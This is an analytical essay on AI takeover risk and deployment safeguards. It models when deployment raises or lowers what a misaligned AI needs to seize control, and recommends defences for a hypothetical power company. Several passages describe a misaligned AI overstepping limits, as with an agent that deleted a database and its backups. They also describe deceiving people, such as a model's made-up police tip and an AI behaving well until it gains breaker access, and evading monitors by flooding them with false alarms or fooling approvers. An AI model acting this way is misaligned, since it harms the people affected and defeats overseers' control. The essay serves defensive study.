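Without deployment, A is 0 and the requirement is D/L. Deployment lowers it if:

(D + g(1 − s)A) ÷ (L + sA) < D ÷ L

Multiplying both sides by L(L + sA) and removing the term DL, which appears on each side, gives g(1 − s)AL < sAD. Dividing by A and rearranging gives:

s ÷ (1 − s) > gL ÷ D

In this model, the share of deployed AI that an attacker can redirect determines whether wider deployment raises or lowers the requirement. The amount of deployment affects only the size of the change.

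Suppose L is 1, D is 100 and g is 0.2. Then c* is 100 without deployment, and deployment lowers c* if s is above about 0.2%, or one system in 500.

| Share the misaligned AI can redirect | Requirement when A = 1,000 | Requirement when A = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 2,100 |
| 0.1% | about 150 | about 191 |
| 1% | about 27 | about 21 |
| 50% | about 0.4 | about 0.2 |

The threshold is low because the misaligned AI starts with so little labour. Redirecting one system in 100 increases its labour 11-fold, while the defenders lose very little. In the last row, the requirement is below 1, so an AI could take over even if its labour were less effective, unit for unit, than the defences.

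Deployment can therefore make a takeover harder in most cases and far easier in a few. Suppose there is a 95% chance that s is 0.1% and a 5% chance that it is 50%, perhaps because half of all deployed systems run on one model that might be misaligned. The average requirement then rises from 100 to about 142. But an AI with a capability of 10, which couldn't have taken over before, now has a 5% chance of being able to.

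Deployment has the opposite effect for a more capable AI. An AI with a capability of 120 could take over without deployment, but with deployment it can do so only in the 5% case. So people who expect to face a very capable misaligned AI have more reason to favour deployment than people who expect a weaker one. Both groups should worry about the 5% case, which is hidden when the cases are averaged.

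### What the model gets wrong

The most serious fault is that s, the share of systems an AI can redirect, is not fixed. A more capable AI could redirect more systems, and better security would reduce the share. Suppose s equals the AI's capability divided by 10,000, and A is 1,000. In tests, an AI with a capability of 10 could redirect 0.1% of systems, which suggests a requirement of about 150. But an AI with a capability of 50 could redirect 0.5%, so the true requirement is about 50, half what it was before deployment. The tests wrongly suggested that deployment had raised the requirement, and tests on today's AI could mislead people in the same way.

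Adding more AI systems also doesn't strengthen defense or attack proportionally. A thousand monitors that share a blind spot may catch little more than one would, and hijacking thousands of devices doesn't help with an attack that needs abilities they lack. Redirected agents might also coordinate poorly, as the ones at Hugging Face often did.

Bono adds that an attacker can aim its AI at the particular defences people have deployed. If the defences are good at spotting intruders, the attacker can put effort into hiding, and if they are good at sorting alarms, it can flood them with false ones. The more defence people deploy, the more the attacker gains by undermining it. In the toy model, g would fall as the attacker put more effort into doing so.

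Finally, the model treats a takeover as a contest of strength, which leaves out the effect of human approval steps. If a takeover can't succeed without a particular officer's agreement, extra labour is useful only if it helps to persuade or replace that officer. The requirement is then the larger of the formula's result and the capability needed to get past the hardest approval step. If fooling the officer takes a capability of 60, the requirement in the table's last row is 60 instead of 0.4. If the army automates the officer's job, the requirement may immediately fall to 0.4.

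### Which conditions favour each side

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is very useful to ask which side the balance favours, since people should try to shift it towards defence whatever the answer. That is good advice for takeover risk too, because people can change several of the conditions that matter:

| Condition | Favours people if | Favours a misaligned AI if |
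|---|---|---|
| Control of deployed AI | An attacker would have to redirect many unrelated systems | One model, supplier or login reaches most of them |
| Flaws | People repair them faster than new software adds more | Old equipment keeps its known flaws for years |
| Rival AI | An aligned AI is close to the leader | The leader is misaligned and far ahead |
| Spending | Weak organisations get good defences too | Only leading companies do |
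| Warnings | Defenders share what they see | Each defender sees only its own part of the attack |
| Speed | Defenders can slow down risky actions | The attack finishes before anyone reacts |

Sharing warnings is the main subject of Bono's model. It compares how much an extra unit of AI helps the attacker with how much it helps the defender, at the point before either has invested. A ratio above 1 favours the attacker. Suppose the ratio is 0.5 when the defender has one system to protect. If the defender has n systems and a fixed amount of attention to divide among them, the ratio becomes:

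0.5 × n ÷ (1 + k(n − 1))

Here k is the degree to which a warning from one system helps to protect the others, from 0 to 1.

| Systems to protect | No sharing (k = 0) | Slight sharing (k = 0.1) | Full sharing (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

With full sharing, the number of systems no longer matters. With 100 systems, even slight sharing makes a large difference. This is encouraging for people facing a takeover attempt, because an attack on many systems leaves many traces for them to connect. Bono notes that a determined attacker might respond with simpler methods that leave fewer traces, but these would also be less powerful.

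Sharing helps less when an attacker compromises a supplier, a weakness that matters especially for AI. The supplier's customers receive the compromised product automatically, and shared warnings can only help them notice what the attacker does next. Organisations will also probably share too little, since each bears the burden of sharing while everyone benefits. Bono argues this on general economic grounds and doesn't derive it from the model.

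Speed can matter even more than the number of defences. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that a small change in the relative speed of attack and defence can offset a very large change in the number of attacks. Suppose an attacker must win a race against a detector at each of ten layers of defence. If the attacker and the detectors are equally fast, the attacker wins half of the races and gets through all ten layers about once in 1,000 attempts. If the detectors are twice as fast, the attacker wins a third of the races and gets through about once in 59,000 attempts. Defenders could then face almost 60 times as many attacks at the same overall risk.

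Defenders can also slow the attacker by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting the speed of transfers or locking accounts. But attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms, and the extra time doesn't help defenders who can't recognise the attack.

Good cyber defences would not be enough against an AI that already commanded a large robot army. Even if a country's power grid were impossible to hack, the robots could take over its control room by force.

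### What experts have forecast

Experts have not yet settled whether wider deployment raises or lowers the requirement. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* predicts that AI will turn rare hacking skills into something any criminal can buy, but says nobody knows how much it will help attackers compared with defenders.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that comes fairly close to this question. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds, and could see each other's reasons and revise their answers. On average, they estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. They estimated a 16.6% chance that competition between developers and states racing to deploy AI would cause one. With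 practical safeguards, the estimate for dangerous capabilities was still above 10%.

These figures don't measure takeover risk. A catastrophe in the survey could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, either of which could happen while people stayed in control. The dangerous capabilities category covers misuse and accidents as well as misalignment. Saeri and colleagues describe the averages as a summary of what experts believe, and don't claim that catastrophes will occur at those rates.

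The survey compared a future with extra safeguards to one without them, but did not distinguish between societies that deploy more or less AI. Experts who disagree about whether deployment raises or lowers the takeover requirement could therefore have given identical answers. To detect this disagreement, a survey would need questions about the same misaligned AI in two societies, one with far more AI deployed than the other.

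## Deployment choices that keep an automated society hard to seize

Organisations that adopt AI decide how many systems to connect it to, who has to approve its actions and how long they could manage without it. Each of these choices changes what a misaligned AI would need to take over, whatever the total amount of AI in use. Organisations are making these choices now, while experts may take years to agree on whether more AI makes a takeover easier or harder.

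A hypothetical company runs the electricity network for a region of a million homes. It wants AI agents to predict equipment failures, schedule repair crews, sort alarms and prepare switching orders, which are instructions to open or close breakers.

### Apollo Research's procedure for high-stakes deployments

Apollo Research proposes that an organisation work through the three factors introduced earlier:

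1. **Deployment context.** The organisation decides whether the use and the place together are high-stakes. It then looks for ways a failure could spread to other systems, for instance by asking a team to play the attacker.
2. **Affordances.** It asks whether the agent needs each tool, works out everything the agent could do with it, and limits the tool accordingly.
3. **Permissions.** It gives the agent the least authority that the task requires, and weighs the benefits of reducing human oversight against the risks.

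In the last two steps, it should also allow for a future AI that talks poorly informed staff into giving it more.

At the electricity company, an agent that predicts transformer failures needs temperature readings and repair records, but it doesn't need to operate breakers. It might also need weather forecasts, which the company could send in an hourly file instead of giving the agent a web browser, which would let it access much more than forecasts.

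The procedure reduces the number of means of influence available to an AI. Its main drawback is that an organisation must give up some uses of AI, and Apollo Research says organisations should be ready to forgo some deployments altogether. It works best for narrow tools, because nobody can list everything an agent could do with a general-purpose tool such as a browser. General-purpose tools account for most of the growth that Stein measured.

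Apollo Research also expects economic and strategic pressure to loosen the limits over time. It compares each change in an AI's abilities or access to a roll of the dice. If each change had a 1% chance of creating a dangerous combination, 50 changes would have about a 40% chance of creating at least one.

### Narrow permissions that expire

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), issued jointly by six security agencies from five countries, advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A power company that followed this advice strictly could let agents schedule crews but not prepare switching orders.

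The agencies also recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, and checking its permissions every time it acts. Authority that one agent delegates to another should expire, and no agent should be able to change its own privileges.

Access that expires limits how much labour a misaligned AI could redirect at once. If 200 agents each need a sensitive system for two hours a week and have permanent access to it, the AI could use all 200 at any time. If access ends when the job does, only two or three agents have it at a typical moment. The AI could still wait for an emergency, such as a storm, when the company gives many agents access at once.

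Expiring permissions also work when nobody has noticed a problem. At a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, participants said isolating one computer may not contain an agent that can use many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They discussed containing agents by restricting their permissions instead.

The main drawbacks of permissions that expire are the staff time they take and the jobs that stall overnight when one runs out. Companies avoid these problems by granting agents too much access. In May 2026 an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses, ran into a login problem during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports the chief executive's claim that the agent had blanket permission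 to delete things without asking.

Narrow permissions can still fail if nobody checks who is giving an agent instructions. In one of the agencies' examples, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has write access to the whole file system. A company also can't restrict agents it doesn't know about. TechInformed cites a survey, commissioned by a security vendor, in which 82% of enterprises had found unknown agents on their systems.

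### A separate network for the machinery

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies issued in December, encourages operators of industrial control systems to send data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI a standing connection back in. A redirected agent could then recommend a bad switching order but couldn't carry it out.

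The agencies also want operators to limit AI's active control of machinery unless a person is involved. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Simpler predictive models already run close to the machinery, for example to spot early signs of a fault.

Separation slows the company down, since its staff have to carry out the AI's recommendations themselves. It also creates a second copy of sensitive data. An intruder who stole the network diagrams and readings could use them to plan a more damaging attack.

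Separation usually fails because of exceptions, such as the private mobile network that let attackers into the smaller Polish heating plant. AI may also come built into equipment, because manufacturers have begun adding it to control devices, some of which need an internet connection. CISA and its partners advise buyers to ask whether a product can work without a connection, and to specify when they can turn its AI features off.

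### Models from different developers

The company could use a second developer's model in two ways. It could divide the agents' jobs between the two models, or it could let the first model act only when the second agrees. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of being misaligned, and that these chances are independent:

| Arrangement | Chance that misaligned AI could act through every agent | Chance that it could act through only half |
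|---|---|---|
| One model does everything | 5% | None |
| Each model does half the jobs | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| One model acts only if the other agrees | 0.25% | None |

Dividing the jobs makes a total loss much less likely but a partial loss more likely. That may be a good trade for a country, which could survive losing half its agents, but a bad one for a hospital, which might not. Requiring agreement looks better in the table, but a single misaligned model could then block useful actions, such as restoring power, and there would be a 9.5% chance of having exactly one such model.

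The 0.25% figure is too optimistic, because different developers' models share many errors and could share a flaw in their training. The company would also have to pay two suppliers, and its better model would often have to wait for the worse one.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and having a person also approve high-stakes ones. If the agents are copies of one misaligned model, only the person is an independent check.

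### Human approval for irreversible actions

Human review is often weak, and it gets weaker when people have too much to review. If the company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, one person working eight hours has less than three seconds for each. If only 20 of those actions are irreversible, the same person can spend 24 minutes on each and ignore the rest.

Opening a breaker is usually reversible, but erasing backups is not, and neither is an action that could burn out a large transformer, which may take more than a year to replace. According to TinyFish, the May 2026 guidance is that organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

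This choice keeps human steps where they matter most, but adds some delay. It has two weaknesses. First, actions that are harmless one at a time can do permanent harm together, as opening 500 breakers on a freezing night would, so the company also needs to limit how many an agent can open in an hour. Second, an AI that decides which actions count as irreversible can exempt its own. People would have to write the list of irreversible actions, and simple software that the agents can't alter would have to enforce it.

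In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their output and stop them. The EU has postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for uses such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, such as lifts. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, and it probably wouldn't cover an AI that only schedules repair crews.

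### Information that bypasses the AI

Managers need a way to find out when the AI is wrong without asking it. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors and what they see and hear themselves. The May 2026 agency guidance recommends that AI agents have no write access to logs.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends using the logs of the systems an agent acts on and treating the agent's own account as an unverified claim. He has a product to sell, but his examples are a good reason not to rely on an AI supplier for warnings. One of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody detected it for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened.

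Independent information is cheap compared with the other choices. The company might need some extra meters, a phone line and a few people with time to look. The safeguard fails if nobody uses the information, or if the "independent" display uses the same sensors as the AI.

### Practised manual fallback

CISA and its partners say that any process that uses AI should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. Traditional automation is often the better first fallback because a program that follows fixed rules can't plan or deceive, and it can run every substation on a power grid at once, which repair crews can't do.

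A working fallback makes it easier to switch the AI off. If fallbacks cut the harm of shutting down from 100 units to 20 in the earlier comparison, the threshold for ordering a shutdown would drop from 20% to 4%, and a misaligned AI would have to hide much better to stay running.

But the company has to pay for staff and software that it hopes never to need. The agencies warn that people who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Old control software can decay too, and an unpatched flaw in it would give intruders another way in. The company could test its fallback by running the whole network, not just one substation, without AI for a day every few months.

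### The October 2026 practices on "control incidents"

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the document calls AI "super intelligence" because an executive order directs US agencies to use that term.

Its subject is the "control incident", in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits their operator set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* contrasts this with an ordinary cybersecurity incident. There, a computer system is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI is the source. The practices cover five stages:

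- **Prepare:** limit agents' access, and expect them to find and exploit gaps in the controls. Start only when senior leaders accept the risk.
- **Detect:** monitor the model, the software around it, the computer and the network. Plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits.
- **Respond:** shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence. Have people, and models from outside the agent's own family, check the key facts.
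- **Recover:** restart only after confirming that the new controls work and would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
- **Report:** tell the organisations affected and the government, and the public where appropriate.

The recovery stage addresses OpenAI's mistake in July of restarting its tests too soon. Replaying the incident against the new controls would probably have shown that the agents could start again.

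The practices would help an electricity company less, because they are mainly for developers and testers and only "may also apply" to organisations that deploy agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as singling out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. The Mitiga co-founder points out in TechRadar that four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 incidents between July and October, and that about half of them reached outside parties, none of which was training or testing an agent at the time. He adds that the monitoring practice leaves out the logins and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts.

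The definition also excludes actions caused by an attacker, for example by hiding instructions in an email. If a misaligned AI at another organisation redirected the electricity company's agents this way, the company would probably record an ordinary cyberattack. Somebody would have to connect that record to the other organisation's report of a control incident.

Following the practices takes money and expertise. Eurasia Review notes that smaller teams may be unable to arrange independent evaluations or maintain protected logs. But National Law Review predicts that the practices will become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed or used AI reasonably, which could give companies a financial reason to follow them.

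### RAND's risk pyramid for robots

The electricity company may also want robots, such as drones that inspect power lines. Vermeer and colleagues arrange the precautions for robots in a pyramid with three layers:

- **Safety by design** is the base. A robot that malfunctions should move to a place where it can wait safely, and people should monitor hazardous work at crucial points.
- **Security requirements** form the middle. Robots should have to meet set standards of protection against both tampering and hacking.
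- **Law and regulation** are at the top. They include liability for manufacturers and bans on the most dangerous uses or combinations of abilities.

Vermeer and colleagues also want designers to favour specialised machines and include only the parts that a job requires. A drone that photographs power lines doesn't need a gripper, and without one a hijacker couldn't use it to grab things. Even a specialised robot may be too risky in some places, so Vermeer and colleagues would allow robot vacuum cleaners in most homes and offices but ban them from the Oval Office.

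They would ban the civilian sale of armed, general-purpose robots that run AGI. They also suggest allowing robots to update their software only while stationary and plugged in at an authorised charging station. This would stop an attacker from reprogramming drones in flight, but an attacker who had taken over the manufacturer's updates could still get a malicious version onto each drone the next time it charged.

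Another suggestion is a radio receiver that makes a malfunctioning robot shut down safely. This would make hijacked robots easier to stop, but anyone who stole the shutdown codes could ground every drone in a region.

Vermeer and colleagues admit that few, if any, across-the-board limits on robots' abilities would avoid an economic cost. Bans are also hard to enforce, because manufacturers could follow the wording while defeating the purpose, and inspectors might not be able to check so many machines. Vermeer and colleagues still argue for starting now, because changing a design is cheap before millions of people own the product.

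### What the electricity company could keep under pressure

A company that runs local power lines seldom has a direct competitor, because nobody builds a second set of lines. But its owners want profits, and its regulator may compare its costs with those of companies in other regions. Suppose AI agents save the company €20 million a year and the six choices in the table below cost €8 million. It can afford them and still gain €12 million. But if the company in the next region skips them, the regulator may ask why this one costs €8 million more to run.

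| Choice | Benefit in an ordinary year | Why the company might drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, expiring permissions | Less damage from mistakes and stolen logins | Staff get tired of renewing them |
| Separate control network | Keeps out ordinary criminals | A new product needs a constant connection |
| Second developer's model | Catches some errors | The two models rarely disagree |
| Approval of irreversible actions | Prevents a few very expensive mistakes | The AI seems to make fewer mistakes than the staff |
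| Independent information | Reveals faulty sensors | Nobody looks at it |
| Practised manual fallback | Helps after storms and software failures | Wages, once the AI does most of the work |

The company would probably keep the first two measures even without a rule, because they protect it from threats it already faces. It could also keep human approval for irreversible actions if the list of those actions stays short. It is most likely to drop the second model and the full manual fallback, because they cost the most and matter most in an event that the company has never experienced and whose victims would mostly be other people. A regulator could prevent this by requiring both in every region and letting all the companies recover the cost through their prices. That is harder in industries such as shipping or banking, where a firm may compete with others that follow different countries' rules.

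The company could also adopt AI in stages, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend, giving agents more access as staff learn the agents' limits. This would catch a careless agent early, but not a misaligned one that behaved well until it had access to the breakers.

The company might therefore let agents do the other three jobs and leave switching orders to people. It would lose some of the savings, but it could still automate switching in any later year. If it automated switching at the start and regretted it five years later, it would have to find and train new operators before it could go back.
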